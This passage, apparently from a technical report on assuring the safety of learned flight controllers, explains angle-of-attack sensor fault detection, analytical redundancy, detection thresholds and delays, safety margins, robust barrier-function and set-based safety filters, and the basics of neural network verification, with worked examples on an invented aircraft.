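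Detecting a fault is easier than correcting it. It only requires that, when up to s sensors are wrong, the state can still be determined after removing any s sensors, because the correct readings then fit only the true state. The revised MCAS, with two vanes, can detect a fault in one vane but cannot correct it.

A moving system offers more information, because the readings at successive moments have to fit its dynamics. Tan, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks*, use the standard linear model

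x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k), y(k) = Cx(k) + e(k)

where x is the state at step k, u the command, y the list of sensor readings and e the errors. The errors can take any value, but only on up to s sensors, and these stay the same throughout. A system is r-sparse observable if the history of readings still determines the state after the removal of any r sensors. The history then fits exactly one state, whatever the errors, if and only if the system is 2s-sparse observable. If it is only s-sparse observable, a finite list of candidate states remains, and a safety filter can look for a command that is safe for all of them. Below that level, there may be infinitely many candidates.

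For a run-time assurance monitor, Al-Eryani proved in 2026 that a condition of this kind is necessary and sufficient when measurements are noise-free, and that it only has to hold for the part of the state that determines safety.

The invented aircraft's state consists of its angle of attack and the rate at which that angle changes. Successive readings from one vane determine both, but a gyroscope gives only the rate. Suppose the aircraft has two vanes and three gyroscopes. Tolerating one arbitrary fault would require being able to determine the state after removing any two sensors. This is impossible if the two are the vanes, because the gyroscopes cannot provide the angle. For example, if one vane reads a constant 3 degrees low, both vanes' readings still change exactly as the gyroscopes predict, so there is no way to tell which vane is right. Three vanes without gyroscopes would tolerate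 one fault, because any one vane is enough to determine the state.

A freeze is easier to handle than an arbitrary fault. If one of the two vanes sticks while the nose is rising, the gyroscopes show that the angle should be changing, so the computer can identify the stuck vane. A narrower fault specification can therefore reduce the number of sensors needed, but someone has to justify leaving the other faults out.

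The designer could also add a fourth value, an angle of attack calculated from lift. If the vanes read 4, 4 and 11 and the calculated value is 11, the values tie two against two, and a majority vote would need five sources to tolerate two arbitrary faults. It would still be reasonable to trust the two values of 11, because water can freeze two vanes at the same angle, while a vane and a lift calculation are unlikely to be wrong by the same amount at the same time. The fault specification should state this judgement about likelihood so that others can challenge it.

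Finding the faulty sensors can take a lot of computation, because the direct method tries every possible group. As Tan, Ong and colleagues (2025) note in *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks*, the problem is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly. Aircraft are small cases, where two faulty sensors among 12 give 66 groups to try, although five among 30 give 142,506. The larger difficulty is that the theory assumes an error-free linear model. With noise and model error, the remaining sensors determine the state only approximately, so a small fault can be mistaken for those errors.

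### Analytical redundancy step by step

Analytical redundancy checks a sensor against a value calculated from other sensors and a model. Raab and Fezans (2024), in *Measuring the Angle of Attack*, studied it on recorded flights of the German Aerospace Center's Airbus A320 research aircraft. For an angle-of-attack vane, the check has four steps.

1. Predict the angle of attack without using the vanes. In nearly steady flight, the wing's lift coefficient is C_L = nW/(PS), where n is the load factor, W the weight, P the dynamic pressure from the Pitot tube and S the wing area. If lift grows in a straight line with the angle, the prediction is α_pred = (C_L − C₀)/C₁, where C₀ is the lift coefficient at zero angle and C₁ its increase per degree.
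2. Subtract the prediction from the reading. The result is the residual, r = α_vane − α_pred. With a vane frozen at 4 degrees and a prediction of 11, it is −7.
3. Compare the size of the residual with a threshold T, and declare a fault if it is larger.
4. Isolate the fault by comparing several residuals, since the airspeed or the model could also be wrong.

The full lift model in the study also has terms for pitch rate, stabiliser and elevator positions and Mach number, with coefficients estimated from more than 360 test manoeuvres. Raab and Fezans compared it with two other predictions. The inertial prediction uses the angle between the nose and the aircraft's motion relative to the ground. The rate prediction uses the rotation of the nose and the bending of the flight path to estimate how fast the angle of attack should be changing.

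All the vanes were working on these flights, so an ideal residual would have stayed at zero.

| Manoeuvre | Lift residual | Inertial residual | Rate residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid elevator steps, pitch rate up to about 10° per second | About 0.3°, with a peak of 1.2° | −1° to 0.5° | Up to about 1° per second |
| Turn at 20° of bank in a 42-knot wind | Near 0 | About 2° | Below 0.2° per second |
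| Slowing down until the angle reached 17.5° | Nearly 2° | Near 0 | Up to 0.3° per second |

The wind caused the error in the turn. A vane measures the angle of the airflow, while the inertial prediction uses motion over the ground. When the aircraft banks, its vertical axis tilts, so part of a horizontal wind acts along that axis and changes the inertial angle. The good inertial result near the stall is less impressive than it looks, because the wind was only about 10 knots.

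The lift prediction failed near the stall because the real lift curve flattens there and the model's does not. It underestimated the angle of attack by nearly 2 degrees, which is the dangerous direction for a protection that used the prediction in place of a vane. Raab and Fezans reject switching off such monitoring near the stall, since real faults matter there too.

The rate residual was little affected by wind or by the shape of the lift curve. But it cannot reveal a constant bias, or a vane that freezes in steady flight, because the measured and predicted rates are then both zero. A designer needs at least one of the other residuals as well. Comparing all three also helps with step 4, because different causes produce different patterns:

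| Cause | Lift residual | Inertial residual | Rate residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanes frozen while the nose rises | Growing | Growing | Large |
| Constant bias on the vanes | Large | Large | Near 0 |
| Airspeed reads too low | Large | Near 0 | Small |
| Turn in a strong wind | Near 0 | Large | Near 0 |

An airspeed reading that is 10 percent low makes the dynamic pressure 19 percent low and the calculated lift coefficient 23 percent high. If the computer used only the lift residual, it might wrongly identify a healthy vane as faulty.

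Sometimes faults in different components produce the same pattern, and the monitor should treat all of those components as suspect. *AI Space Cortex* (2025), which describes a test system for robotic space exploration, calls such a set of components an ambiguity group. In that system, the sensor at the end of a robot arm and the model of the arm's geometry formed one such group.

Simulations by Wong and colleagues show why a run-time assurance monitor should check residuals as well as safety limits. They made the engine's fan speed sensor read 500 revolutions per minute too low. A monitor that checked only safety and operating limits switched to the backup controller, returned control to the advanced controller after the limits had been satisfied for one second, and soon had to switch again. It repeated this cycle for most of the run. When the monitor also required the residuals to stay within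 1 percent, it reacted earlier and returned control only twice. In a separate test, however, the system raised two false alarms before the researchers introduced any error.

### Missed faults, false alarms and delay

Even with healthy sensors, the residual scatters around zero. Suppose the scatter follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a fault shifts its mean by μ. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) gives the standard formulas for the probability of a false alarm and of a detection at a single check:

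p_false = 2Q(T/σ)

p_detect = Q((T − μ)/σ) + Q((T + μ)/σ)

Here Q(z) is the probability that a normal variable exceeds its mean by more than z standard deviations. Raising T reduces false alarms but makes each check less likely to detect a given fault.

We assume σ = 0.5 degrees for the invented aircraft and 25 checks a second, the rate at which the A330's computers checked the angle of attack. The table compares three rules for declaring a fault.

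| Rule | False alarms | Average time to detect a 2-degree bias |
|---|---|---|
| Residual above 1.5° once | 243 per hour | 0.05 seconds |
| Residual above 3° once | One in 5,600 hours | 1.8 seconds |
| Residual above 1.5° at four checks in a row | One in 210,000 hours | 0.25 seconds |

In this calculation, waiting for four checks in a row beats the higher threshold on both counts, but the calculation assumes that errors at successive checks are independent. That is roughly true of electronic noise but false for wind and model error. In the A320's turn, the inertial residual stayed near 2 degrees, so even a rule that waited for forty checks would have raised a false alarm. The lift residual near the stall would also have crossed the 1.5-degree threshold. The false-alarm rates in the table are therefore far too low for a real aircraft, and realistic rates can only come from flight data that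 includes wind and hard manoeuvres.

EASA's NADIR project makes this kind of testing a separate task. Its researchers are to design monitors for simultaneous faults in angle of attack, total pressure, static pressure and altitude, and the test plan requires that the monitors raise no false alarms.

A threshold that changes during operation can reduce false alarms. *Design of a Health Monitoring System for a Planetary Exploration Rover* (2024) uses a constant threshold plus a term that grows when the command input changes quickly, because model errors are larger then. But on an aircraft, the threshold would be highest during a fast pitch-up, when a frozen vane is most dangerous. A designer who uses such a threshold therefore has to calculate the detection time with the threshold's highest value.

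Slow faults need a different approach because a drift of 0.1 degrees per second takes 15 seconds to reach a threshold of 1.5 degrees. *UAV-SEAD* (2026), which presents a dataset of drone anomalies, cites earlier work that singled out stuck and drifting sensors as particularly challenging. Summing small residuals over a longer time can reveal a drift sooner, but it also adds up any lasting model error.

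Some faults stay hidden however long the detector waits. The detector in *Sparse Fault Detection in Linear Systems* (2026) can respond only to the visible part of a fault, which is the part that a different starting state could not explain. A constant bias on an aircraft's only vane has no visible part if the vane is compared only with gyroscopes, because a different starting angle would produce the same readings. The paper derives thresholds that give an exact false-alarm probability even when the starting state is unknown, and confirms them in 4,000 simulated fault-free trials for each condition.

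After an alarm, the software may still identify the wrong sensor as faulty. *Sensor Diagnosis for Fuel and Emissions Monitoring in Heavy-Duty Diesel Vehicles* (2026) includes a test on simulated data from 84 turbofan engines, with the threshold set beforehand at the 95th percentile of scores from 30 others. When a faulty sensor triggered an alarm, the method identified the right sensor in 89.4 percent of cases. In the rest, it would have replaced a good reading and kept the bad one. About one in twenty scores from the 30 engines lay above the threshold. That rate may suit a maintenance system, but in a flight control monitor with 25 checks a second, scores would exceed such a threshold more than once a second.

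### Virtual sensors and the limits of their training data

A virtual sensor is software that calculates a quantity from other measurements, and a learned virtual sensor does this with a trained network. Either can provide the prediction for a residual or replace a failed sensor. Replacing a sensor is much more demanding, because any error in the calculated value then goes directly into the envelope protection.

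Some virtual sensors need no model of the particular aircraft. De Pasquale, Tarascio and colleagues (2024), in *Implementation of Unscented Kalman Filter and Complementary Filter*, combined an attitude estimator with a scheme that calculates the flow angles from airspeed, acceleration, rotation and wind. On simulated flight data with a brief elevator and rudder movement, the flow angle error was on the order of 0.1 degrees most of the time. They argue that the scheme does not depend on the aircraft's configuration or flight regime, which strongly affect learned and model-based sensors. However, the scheme uses measured airspeed, so a blocked Pitot tube would corrupt its results. The integrated system also still needs testing on real flight data.

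A virtual sensor can also estimate airspeed. *Airspeed estimation for UAVs using only propeller feedback* (Ntouros, Kelley and Smeur, 2025) calculates a drone's airspeed from the power and rotational speed of its propeller, with a normalised error of 5 percent on flights not used to build the model. The method is valuable because it has no tube for ice or insects to block, but it is less useful for predicting the angle of attack from lift. A 5 percent error in airspeed would cause an error of about 10 percent in the dynamic pressure, and therefore in the angle measured from the point of zero lift. At 10 degrees above that point, the error would be about 1 degree.

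Learned sensors have given promising results under the conditions they were trained on. In *Estimating Flow Velocity and Vehicle Angle-of-Attack from Non-invasive Piezoelectric Structural Measurements*, Smith, Swift and colleagues (2026) trained a network to infer the angle of attack from vibrations in a vehicle's skin, with a mean error of 0.44 degrees. The test data came from the middle of the same 16 wind-tunnel runs as the training data, so the network had already learned from the moments just before and after. The result shows that the vibrations contain the information needed to estimate the angle, but a new flight in different conditions would be a much harder test.

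Flight data for training is often scarce near the edge of the envelope. In *Neural Network Enabled Synthetic Air Data System*, Sahu and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict flow angles from flight test data and filled gaps in the envelope with simulated data. This is practical, but in those gaps the network can be only as accurate as the simulator, which may be badly wrong, as Foster and colleagues found. If the learned controller was trained in the same simulator, the controller and the sensor meant to check it may both be wrong at the same angle.

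A network can output a reasonable-looking number even for inputs outside its training data. One trained only on angles up to 12 degrees might output 11 or 12 when the true angle is 16. A reviewer should ask for a plot of the training data by angle, rate, speed and flap setting, and for a test on a whole region withheld from training, such as everything above 10 degrees. A random split of the data does not test performance outside the training range. *Augmented Imagefication* uses a stricter split than most, keeping all its real flight data for testing and including aircraft absent from training.

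Current evidence suggests that virtual sensors are better suited to checking vanes than to replacing them near the stall. If the true angle of attack is 11 degrees and two vanes are frozen at 4, a prediction that is 2 degrees low still differs from the vane readings by 5 degrees. But the same 2-degree error would be unsafe if the prediction were the only input to a protection system that lets the wing come within 1 degree of its limit.

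### How much time the detector has

The recoverable set determines how quickly the detector must find the fault. Until it does, the monitor classifies the aircraft as safe and lets the learned controller command full nose-up. The formula for a delayed switch therefore applies, with a delay τ equal to the detection time plus the switching time.

Suppose a gross fault goes unnoticed for 0.5 seconds and switching takes 0.1 seconds, so τ = 0.6 seconds. The angle of attack is rising at 10 degrees per second when the fault begins. During the delay, it rises by 10 × 0.6 + ½ × 20 × 0.6² = 9.6 degrees, and its rate reaches 22 degrees per second. Stopping the rise takes another 22²/40 = 12.1 degrees. The total of 21.7 degrees exceeds the whole envelope from zero to the 15-degree limit, so the recovery fails from any starting angle in that range.

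If the learned controller's nose-up command is limited to 4 degrees per second squared, the angle rises by 6.7 degrees during the delay, the rate reaches only 12.4 degrees per second, and stopping takes another 3.8 degrees. The total is about 10.6 degrees, so the aircraft can recover if it starts at 4.4 degrees or less.

| Detection time, with 0.1 seconds for switching | Angle needed, full command range | Angle needed, nose-up limited to 4° per second squared |
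|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.7° | 3.7° |
| 0.3 seconds | 13.7° | 7.7° |
| 0.5 seconds | 21.7° | 10.6° |
| 1 second | 48.7° | 18.6° |

The limit on the learned controller must apply at all times, not only after the input manager reports a problem, because the damage happens before the fault is detected.

The designer can also calculate the time allowed for detection from the available angle. If the aircraft must be able to recover from 5 degrees, it has 10 degrees to use. With the full command range, this allows 0.19 seconds, or four checks at 25 a second. With the limited range, it allows 0.46 seconds.

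A freeze takes longer to detect than a sudden jump because the residual starts at zero. Suppose the vanes stick just as the learned controller commands full nose-up, and the monitor predicts the angle from the gyroscopes. Ignoring noise, the residual after t seconds is 10t + 10t² degrees, which passes 1.5 degrees after 0.13 seconds. Waiting for four checks in a row can add another 0.16 seconds, so detection takes up to about 0.3 seconds. With the full command range, the aircraft then needs 13.7 degrees of room to recover, so it must start at 1.3 degrees or below. With the limited range, detection takes about as long, but the aircraft can recover from a start as high as 7.3 degrees.

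If the vanes froze earlier, in steady cruise, their readings stay correct until the angle starts to change, and the dangerous period begins only then. A test that freezes a vane in level flight and waits for an alarm therefore provides little evidence about safety. The test should begin the manoeuvre after the freeze and measure how far the true angle moves before the backup takes over.

These time limits apply to large errors. A bias of 1 degree may never cross a 1.5-degree threshold, but on its own it cannot take the aircraft far out of its envelope. Making the detector sensitive enough to catch it would produce constant false alarms. It is better to tolerate such errors and start the recovery earlier, by a margin equal to the largest error that can go undetected.

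## Setting safety margins for sensor errors that remain

A residual check can miss a vane error as large as its threshold plus the error in the predicted angle of attack. Suppose the threshold is 1.5 degrees and the lift model's prediction is 1.5 degrees too low. If the vane reads 3 degrees low, the residual is only −1.5 degrees and the check raises no alarm. Given the error in the A320 research aircraft's lift prediction close to the stall, a check with the same threshold would miss a vane error of almost 3.5 degrees.

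Healthy sensors also have small errors from noise, lag and calibration. The calculations below for the invented aircraft assume that these errors are at most 1 degree in angle and 1 degree per second in rate, and that an undetected bias can reach 3 degrees.

### Switching earlier

The simplest way to set the margin is to assume that every reading is wrong by the full error bound in the dangerous direction. At a measured rate of 10 degrees per second, the true rate could be 11. With the 0.1-second delay, the aircraft then needs 1.1 + 0.1 + 13²/40 = 5.4 degrees to stop the rise. The true angle could also be 1 degree above the reading, so the switch must happen by a measured angle of 8.6 degrees instead of 10.3. With an angle bias of 3 degrees instead of 1, the switch must happen by 6.6 degrees.

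| Measured rate (degrees per second) | Latest angle, no error | Errors of 1° and 1° per second | Errors of 3° and 1° per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.8 | 13.6 | 11.6 |
| 5 | 13.2 | 11.7 | 9.7 |
| 10 | 10.3 | 8.6 | 6.6 |
| 15 | 6.2 | 4.2 | 2.2 |
| 20 | 0.8 | −1.4 | −3.4 |

An angle-of-attack error reduces the usable angle by the same amount at every pitch rate, but a pitch-rate error reduces it more when the nose is rising fast. An error of 1 degree per second reduces the usable angle by 0.7 degrees at a pitch rate of 10 degrees per second and by 1.2 degrees at 20. An agile aircraft may therefore gain more from a better gyroscope than from a better angle-of-attack vane.

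### Adding the error to the barrier condition

A safety filter adjusts commands continuously, so its margin has to go into the barrier condition, ḣ(x, u) + γh(x) ≥ 0. For many machines, the command enters ḣ linearly:

ḣ(x, u) = p(x) + r(x)u

Here p is the rate at which h changes without any command, and r is the effect of each unit of command. On the invented aircraft with a rising angle, p = −q and r = −q/20.

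The filter has only the estimate x̂, which may differ from the true state x by up to ε. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, worked out how much to add to the condition:

1. Let c(x, u) = p(x) + r(x)u + γh(x). Safety requires c to be zero or more at the true state.
2. Find constants L_p, L_r and L_h that limit how much p, r and h can change per unit of change in the state. Mathematicians call these Lipschitz constants.
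3. Between x̂ and x, c can then change by at most ε(L_p + γL_h + L_r|u|).
4. If c is at least this large at the estimate, it is zero or more at the true state.

The filter therefore enforces

p(x̂) + r(x̂)u + γh(x̂) ≥ ε(L_p + γL_h + L_r|u|)

and a function h for which such a command always exists is a measurement-robust control barrier function. The allowance on the right is proportional to the error bound and vanishes when the bound is zero. It also grows with the command, because an error in the state causes an error in the predicted effect of the command. On the invented aircraft, full nose-down command adds 9 degrees per second to ḣ if the true rate is 9, and 11 if it is 11. A command half as strong has half that uncertainty.

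Suppose the measured angle is 9 degrees, the measured rate is 10 degrees per second and γ is 4. The ordinary filter would permit a nose-up acceleration of up to 8 degrees per second squared. With errors of 1 degree and 1 degree per second, and constants valid for rates up to 20 degrees per second, the allowance is 9 + 0.05|u|. The filter then requires a nose-down acceleration of at least 11.1 degrees per second squared.

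Checking every state within the error bounds directly would require only 5.6. The allowance is too large partly because it adds up errors that cannot all do harm at once. For example, if the true rate is higher than measured, the angle rises faster, but a nose-down command is also more effective. The formula counts both differences as harmful. At a rate of 10 with no delay, the ordinary condition has a solution up to a measured angle of 12.5 degrees, the direct check up to 11.0 and the measurement-robust condition only up to 10.0.

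Dean and colleagues also state the direct check, but note that it can be hard to verify and may be impossible to include in a convex optimisation (one that standard solvers handle reliably). Their own condition keeps the optimisation convex, which is a good reason to accept some extra caution.

They also derive the largest error for which the condition can still be met:

ε < max{ |r(x̂)| / L_r , (p(x̂) + γh(x̂)) / (L_p + γL_h) }

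If ε is below the second value, the aircraft is safe without any command. If ε is below the first, a strong enough command can always keep it safe, because the command's effect on h exceeds the uncertainty in that effect. But the first value assumes commands have no upper limit. In the example above, the formula allows errors of almost 10 degrees and 10 degrees per second. With acceleration limited to 20 degrees per second squared, the largest acceptable errors are 1.4 degrees and 1.4 degrees per second. A reviewer should repeat this calculation with the real actuator range.

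Dean and colleagues tested the method on a simulated Segway. With a constant offset of 0.2 in the measured pitch angle, the ordinary filter let the Segway leave its safe set, but the measurement-robust filter did not. The result was the same when a model trained on 800 camera images estimated position and pitch. The simulation is encouraging, but the proof does not strictly cover it. The estimation error in the successful run reached 0.201, slightly above the 0.2 that the filter assumed. The researchers also calculated the Lipschitz constants from slopes between neighbouring grid points, which can miss a steeper slope in between.

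### Building the filter without an error bound

Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025), in *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, treat a wrong estimate as a wrong command. The filter calculates its command from x̂, and this command differs by some amount from the one it would have calculated from x. Let d be the largest such difference. In its simplest form, their robust condition is

p(x̂) + r(x̂)u + γh(x̂) ≥ m₁|r(x̂)| + m₂r(x̂)²

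where the designer chooses the positive constants m₁ and m₂. If d is no larger than m₁, the machine stays in the original safe set. If d is larger, the machine stays in an expanded set, in which h can fall as low as −(d − m₁)²/(4γm₂).

On the invented aircraft, at a rate of 10 degrees per second, a 1-degree error in the angle changes the filter's command by 8 degrees per second squared. If we assume this is the largest change anywhere and ignore the actuator limits, the aircraft stays below 15 degrees with m₁ = 8 but can reach 15.5 degrees with m₁ = 4 and m₂ = 2.

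This gradual loss of protection is useful for a limit that the machine may briefly exceed, but 15.5 degrees is already past the stall. For a critical limit, the designer has to move the boundary inward by the amount the set could expand, and calculating that amount requires an error bound. Nanayakkara and colleagues likewise say that their filter can be built and run without a bound, but that the exact guarantee requires one. They also prove that a robust barrier function exists whenever an ordinary one does, though again only if commands are unlimited.

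Large constants make the filter overcautious when the estimate is good. *Safe Navigation under State Uncertainty* (Daş, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2025) therefore adjusts these constants during operation. The researchers' software samples states within the current error bound, calculates the filter's command for each, and chooses constants that minimise the expansion of the safe set. They tested it on a tracked robot that estimates its position from a camera and inertial sensors, and reported better overall performance than with existing versions. However, a finite sample can miss the state at which the command changes most.

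### Keeping every state that fits the data

A safety margin around a single estimate works poorly when sensors disagree. A set-based filter keeps every state that fits the data and allows only commands that are safe for all of them. If the vanes read 4, 4 and 11 degrees and either value could be right, the filter must enforce the upper limit as if the angle were 11 degrees.

Earlier data can make the set smaller. Suppose the vanes on the invented aircraft were healthy a tenth of a second ago and showed an angle between 6 and 8 degrees, with a rate of at most 11 degrees per second. The angle can have risen by at most 1.2 degrees since then, even under full nose-up command. If a fault now widens the vanes' error bound to 3 degrees and they read 8 degrees, the true angle could be as high as 11 degrees based on that reading alone. The earlier data lowers this limit to 9.2 degrees. This benefit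 fades within seconds as rate errors accumulate, and it disappears if the vanes were already wrong.

Tan, Sundar and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Safety Filter*, built such a filter for a drone. Up to s of its p measurements may be arbitrarily wrong, as under an attack, and the others have bounded noise. Each cycle works as follows:

1. For every group of p − s measurements, the software finds the past state that best explains the group's recent readings.
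2. If even the best explanation requires more noise than the bound allows, it discards the group.
3. For each remaining group, it uses the model and the past commands to move the state forward to the present, and adds a region around it to account for noise.
4. It calculates a barrier condition for each region and finds the command closest to the desired one that satisfies all the conditions.

The drone had two copies of each of four measurements, its position and velocity along two horizontal axes. The filter could tolerate any error in one of the eight. The filter used a simplified linear model in which the autopilot makes the drone follow a velocity command. The theorem guarantees safety only if step 4 always has a solution, which Tan and colleagues describe as hard to verify in general. When there was no solution, their drone received a command to stop.

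The researchers tested the secure filter in simulation and then on a real drone, with waypoints just inside the edge of a square flight area. They first ran an ordinary safety filter, then corrupted one position measurement. In simulation, a constant value and a wrong scale factor took the drone out of the area, while added noise and a small shift did not. On the real drone, a larger shift also took it out of the area. In each case, the drone returned to the area and resumed its route after the researchers switched on the secure filter, but with the shifted measurement, the real drone stayed further from one side of the area than it needed to.

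These flights are good evidence that the calculation runs on a real aircraft and handles one bad measurement. They are weaker evidence about how it handles real sensor faults, because the second set of measurements in the hardware test was an exact copy of the first. Two independent healthy sensors would have disagreed slightly, and the filter would have had to distinguish that disagreement from the fault. A failed satellite receiver could also corrupt position and velocity together, but the filter allows for only one wrong measurement out of eight.

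A companion paper, *Secure Safety Filter Design for Sampled-data Nonlinear Systems under Sensor Spoofing Attacks* (Tan, Ong and colleagues, 2025), extends the method to machines that no linear model describes well. The extended method calculates a past state from each group of sensors and keeps that state only if a simulation starting from it reproduces the group's readings. Tan, Ong and colleagues tested the method in a numerical simulation of a simple vehicle.

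*Barrier Certificate based Safe Control for LiDAR-based Systems under Sensor Faults* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier design that uses a laser scanner (LiDAR) to decide which position estimates to keep. The software computes an estimate from each of several groups of navigation sensors. It then uses a stored map to calculate what the scanner should measure from each estimated position, and discards estimates that do not match the real scan. Part of the scan may also be wrong, but only within a sector of about 8 degrees, so the software leaves out one sector at a time and looks for a match in the rest. The filter then looks for a command that is safe for all the remaining estimates. Because the noise in the model is random, the guarantee is a probability of staying safe. In a simulated city, a delivery drone using this design avoided the obstacles, while one using a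 baseline design crashed.

The 8-degree limit is based on what attackers' equipment can do. Rain or a dirty lens could corrupt a much wider part of the scan, and a building missing from the map would look like a fault. Zhang and colleagues followed earlier work on fault-tolerant barrier functions for navigation sensors. Later versions use a neural network as the barrier function, which also needs to be verified.

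### GUARDIAN

GUARDIAN, the filter by Rober and colleagues, represents the possible states as a box. To calculate the box for a network that reads camera images, a verification program finds the range of estimates the network could produce if every pixel were wrong by up to a set amount. The software then adds the network's own error, measured beforehand. The filter finds the lowest Hamilton-Jacobi value V that any state in the box could lead to at the next step under the worst disturbance. If this value is negative, the filter replaces the desired command with the one that maximizes it.

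In the taxiing simulation, disturbed images led an unfiltered aircraft off a 20-metre-wide runway, while the filtered aircraft stayed on it. For about 3 metres of travel, the box extended beyond the safe set, and the filter commanded the sharpest possible right turn. The proof covers such moments if the same direction of command is safe for every state in the part of the box near the boundary, because some command can keep the true state safe and the strongest command in that direction is at least as good. The invented aircraft has this property near its upper limit, since full nose-down command is best for every state with a rising angle.

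A second simulation shows why one fixed margin can be wasteful. A vehicle estimated its position from its distances to four landmarks, with errors of up to 0.05 in each distance. When the landmarks formed a triangle instead of a square, the same distance errors caused larger position errors in some places. GUARDIAN stayed further from the boundary there and kept every sample trajectory safe, unlike an ordinary Hamilton-Jacobi filter.

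Each step took 32 milliseconds to compute in the taxiing example and 4 milliseconds with the smaller network in the landmark example, compared with simulation steps of 100 milliseconds in both. The proof covers only machines with a single command, though the researchers could split the landmark vehicle into two such systems. The value function also needs a grid calculated in advance, which limits the number of states, as is usual for such grids. The bound on pixel errors excludes some common faults. For example, a frozen camera delivers a sharp image of the wrong place, and its pixels may be wrong by far more than the bound.

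Rober and colleagues compared GUARDIAN with the three barrier methods on a system with one state, whose sensor is much less accurate near the lower limit. The measurement-robust and robust filters stayed safe but were more cautious, and the filter that adjusts its constants crossed the lower limit. When the researchers doubled the sensor error, the measurement-robust optimisation found no solution and the robust filters no longer guaranteed the original limit, but GUARDIAN remained safe. The researchers note that the other methods were not designed for attacks. A test on one simple system, chosen by GUARDIAN's designers, is also not enough evidence to tell which method is best.

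| Method | Error model | Guarantee | Computing cost | Loss of operating room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier switching | Bounded errors in angle and rate | Recovery for every error within the bounds | A few lines of arithmetic | 1.7° on the invented aircraft at 10° per second |
| Dean and colleagues | Known bound, which may vary with the measurement | Original safe set, if a suitable command exists | One convex optimisation per step | 2.5° in the same case without delay, against 1.5° for a direct check |
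| Nanayakkara and colleagues | Any bounded error | Original set for small errors, expanded set for larger ones | One formula per step if commands are unlimited | Set by the chosen constants |
| Daş and colleagues | Bound that may change during operation | As above, but tuned from samples | Many filter calculations per step | Less than with fixed constants |
| Tan and colleagues (drone) | A few arbitrary sensors, bounded noise on the rest | Safe if a suitable command always exists | One small optimisation per sensor group, then one for the command | Large when the possible states are far apart |
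| Zhang and colleagues | Random noise, faulty navigation sensors, one corrupted scan sector | Safe with a given probability | Scan comparisons for each estimate and sector | Depends on which estimates remain |
| Rober and colleagues | Bounded error in a network's input | Original safe set, under two assumptions | 4 to 32 ms per step, plus a grid in advance | Varies with the sensor's local accuracy |

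For an angle-of-attack limit with only two states, earlier switching is hard to improve on because a reviewer can check it by hand. The set-based methods become worthwhile when sensors can disagree widely or a camera supplies the state.

### A safe margin that leaves too little room

Suppose the invented aircraft regularly pitches up through 8 degrees at 10 degrees per second. With a margin for healthy sensors, the monitor does not switch until 8.6 degrees, so the aircraft can do this. With a margin for a 3-degree bias, the monitor switches at 6.6 degrees and interrupts the manoeuvre every time. Both margins are safe, but the aircraft cannot do its job with the second.

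A margin cannot cover every fault in the specification either. To allow for the 21-degree bias from the Lion Air flight, the monitor would have to switch at −11.4 degrees, and the learned controller could never fly, so the detector has to find errors of this size. Lowering the detection threshold by half a degree widens the operating range by half a degree, but it also causes more false alarms, each of which takes the learned controller out of command. The designer should therefore count the unnecessary interventions per flight hour caused by the margin and by false alarms, and choose a threshold that keeps their total low.

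Shortening the delay or limiting the learned controller's acceleration is a better way to regain room than assuming smaller errors. With the 3-degree bias, halving the delay to 0.05 seconds raises the switching point from 6.6 to 7.8 degrees. Limiting the controller's nose-up acceleration to 5 degrees per second squared alone raises it to 7.6 degrees. Both changes together raise it to 8.3 degrees, which is enough for the manoeuvre.

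The margin can also depend on the condition of the sensors. The monitor could allow for an error of 1 degree when three vanes agree and 3 degrees when only one vane is left. This is reasonable only if the fault specification rules out a bias shared by all three vanes. Otherwise the monitor would use its smallest margin when all three vanes are wrong.

### When no command is safe

Sometimes no command is safe in every possible state, because different states require opposite commands. Suppose the invented aircraft also has a lower limit of −5 degrees, and its sensor readings are consistent with two states. In one, the angle is 12.5 degrees and rising at 10 degrees per second, so only a full nose-down command can prevent a stall. In the other, the angle is −2.5 degrees and falling at the same rate, so only a full nose-up command can keep it above the lower limit.

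Intervening earlier would not have solved this. Any command changes both rates by the same amount, so the two possible angles keep moving apart by 20 degrees each second. They are 15 degrees apart and the envelope is 20 degrees wide, so after a quarter of a second they cannot both be inside it. The argument in Al-Eryani's paper applies here, so no filter can do better with the same measurements. The aircraft needs another measurement, in this case from a rate sensor that does not fail with the others. Designers can find such cases before flight by searching for pairs of states that the sensors might not distinguish and that have no safe command in common.

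If the case still occurs in flight, the filter needs a defined response. A common one, described by Dean and colleagues, is to let the optimisation violate the safety condition at a large penalty. The solver then always returns a command, but the command may be unsafe, and the output doesn't show this unless the software also reports the size of the violation. A monitor should switch to the backup when the violation exceeds a small tolerance.

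Stopping, as the drone did, is a good response for a machine that can hover, although the autopilot still needs a usable velocity measurement to hold it still. An aeroplane has to keep flying, so it needs a different response. If one limit is critical and the other can be exceeded briefly, the filter can protect the critical one first. It can also switch to a backup that does not use the disputed sensors. A reviewer should ask for a list of every condition in which the optimisation has no solution, with the command the actuators receive in each.

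## Verifying the learned controller and the loop it sits in

The margins calculated so far allow for any command from the learned controller at any moment. This is safe, but the margins are larger than necessary if the controller behaves well near the limits. A proof about the controller's behaviour can justify reducing them and limit how often the protection has to act. Such a proof becomes essential where no full backup exists, as on an aircraft that taxis by camera or one whose protection has shut down after a sensor failure.

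A neural network verifier is a program that takes a network, a range for each input and a requirement on the output. It tries either to prove that the output meets the requirement for every combination of inputs within those ranges, or to find a counterexample, which is a combination for which the output violates the requirement.

### Bounding the output of a small network

Suppose two sensors, a and b, each read between 10 and 11 degrees, and a small network calculates ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a). ReLU, the rectified linear unit, leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Many networks consist of layers of weighted sums, each followed by ReLU. This network calculates how far apart the two readings are, but a verifier has to work that out from the arithmetic.

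The quickest method computes an interval for the result of each operation in turn. Both differences lie between −1 and 1, so each ReLU lies between 0 and 1, and the sum is at most 2. This bound is correct but loose, because the output could reach 2 only if a exceeded b and b exceeded a at the same time.

Splitting the problem on the sign of a − b removes the contradiction. If a is at least b, the second ReLU is zero and the output is a − b, which is at most 1. The other case gives the same bound, so the true maximum is 1.

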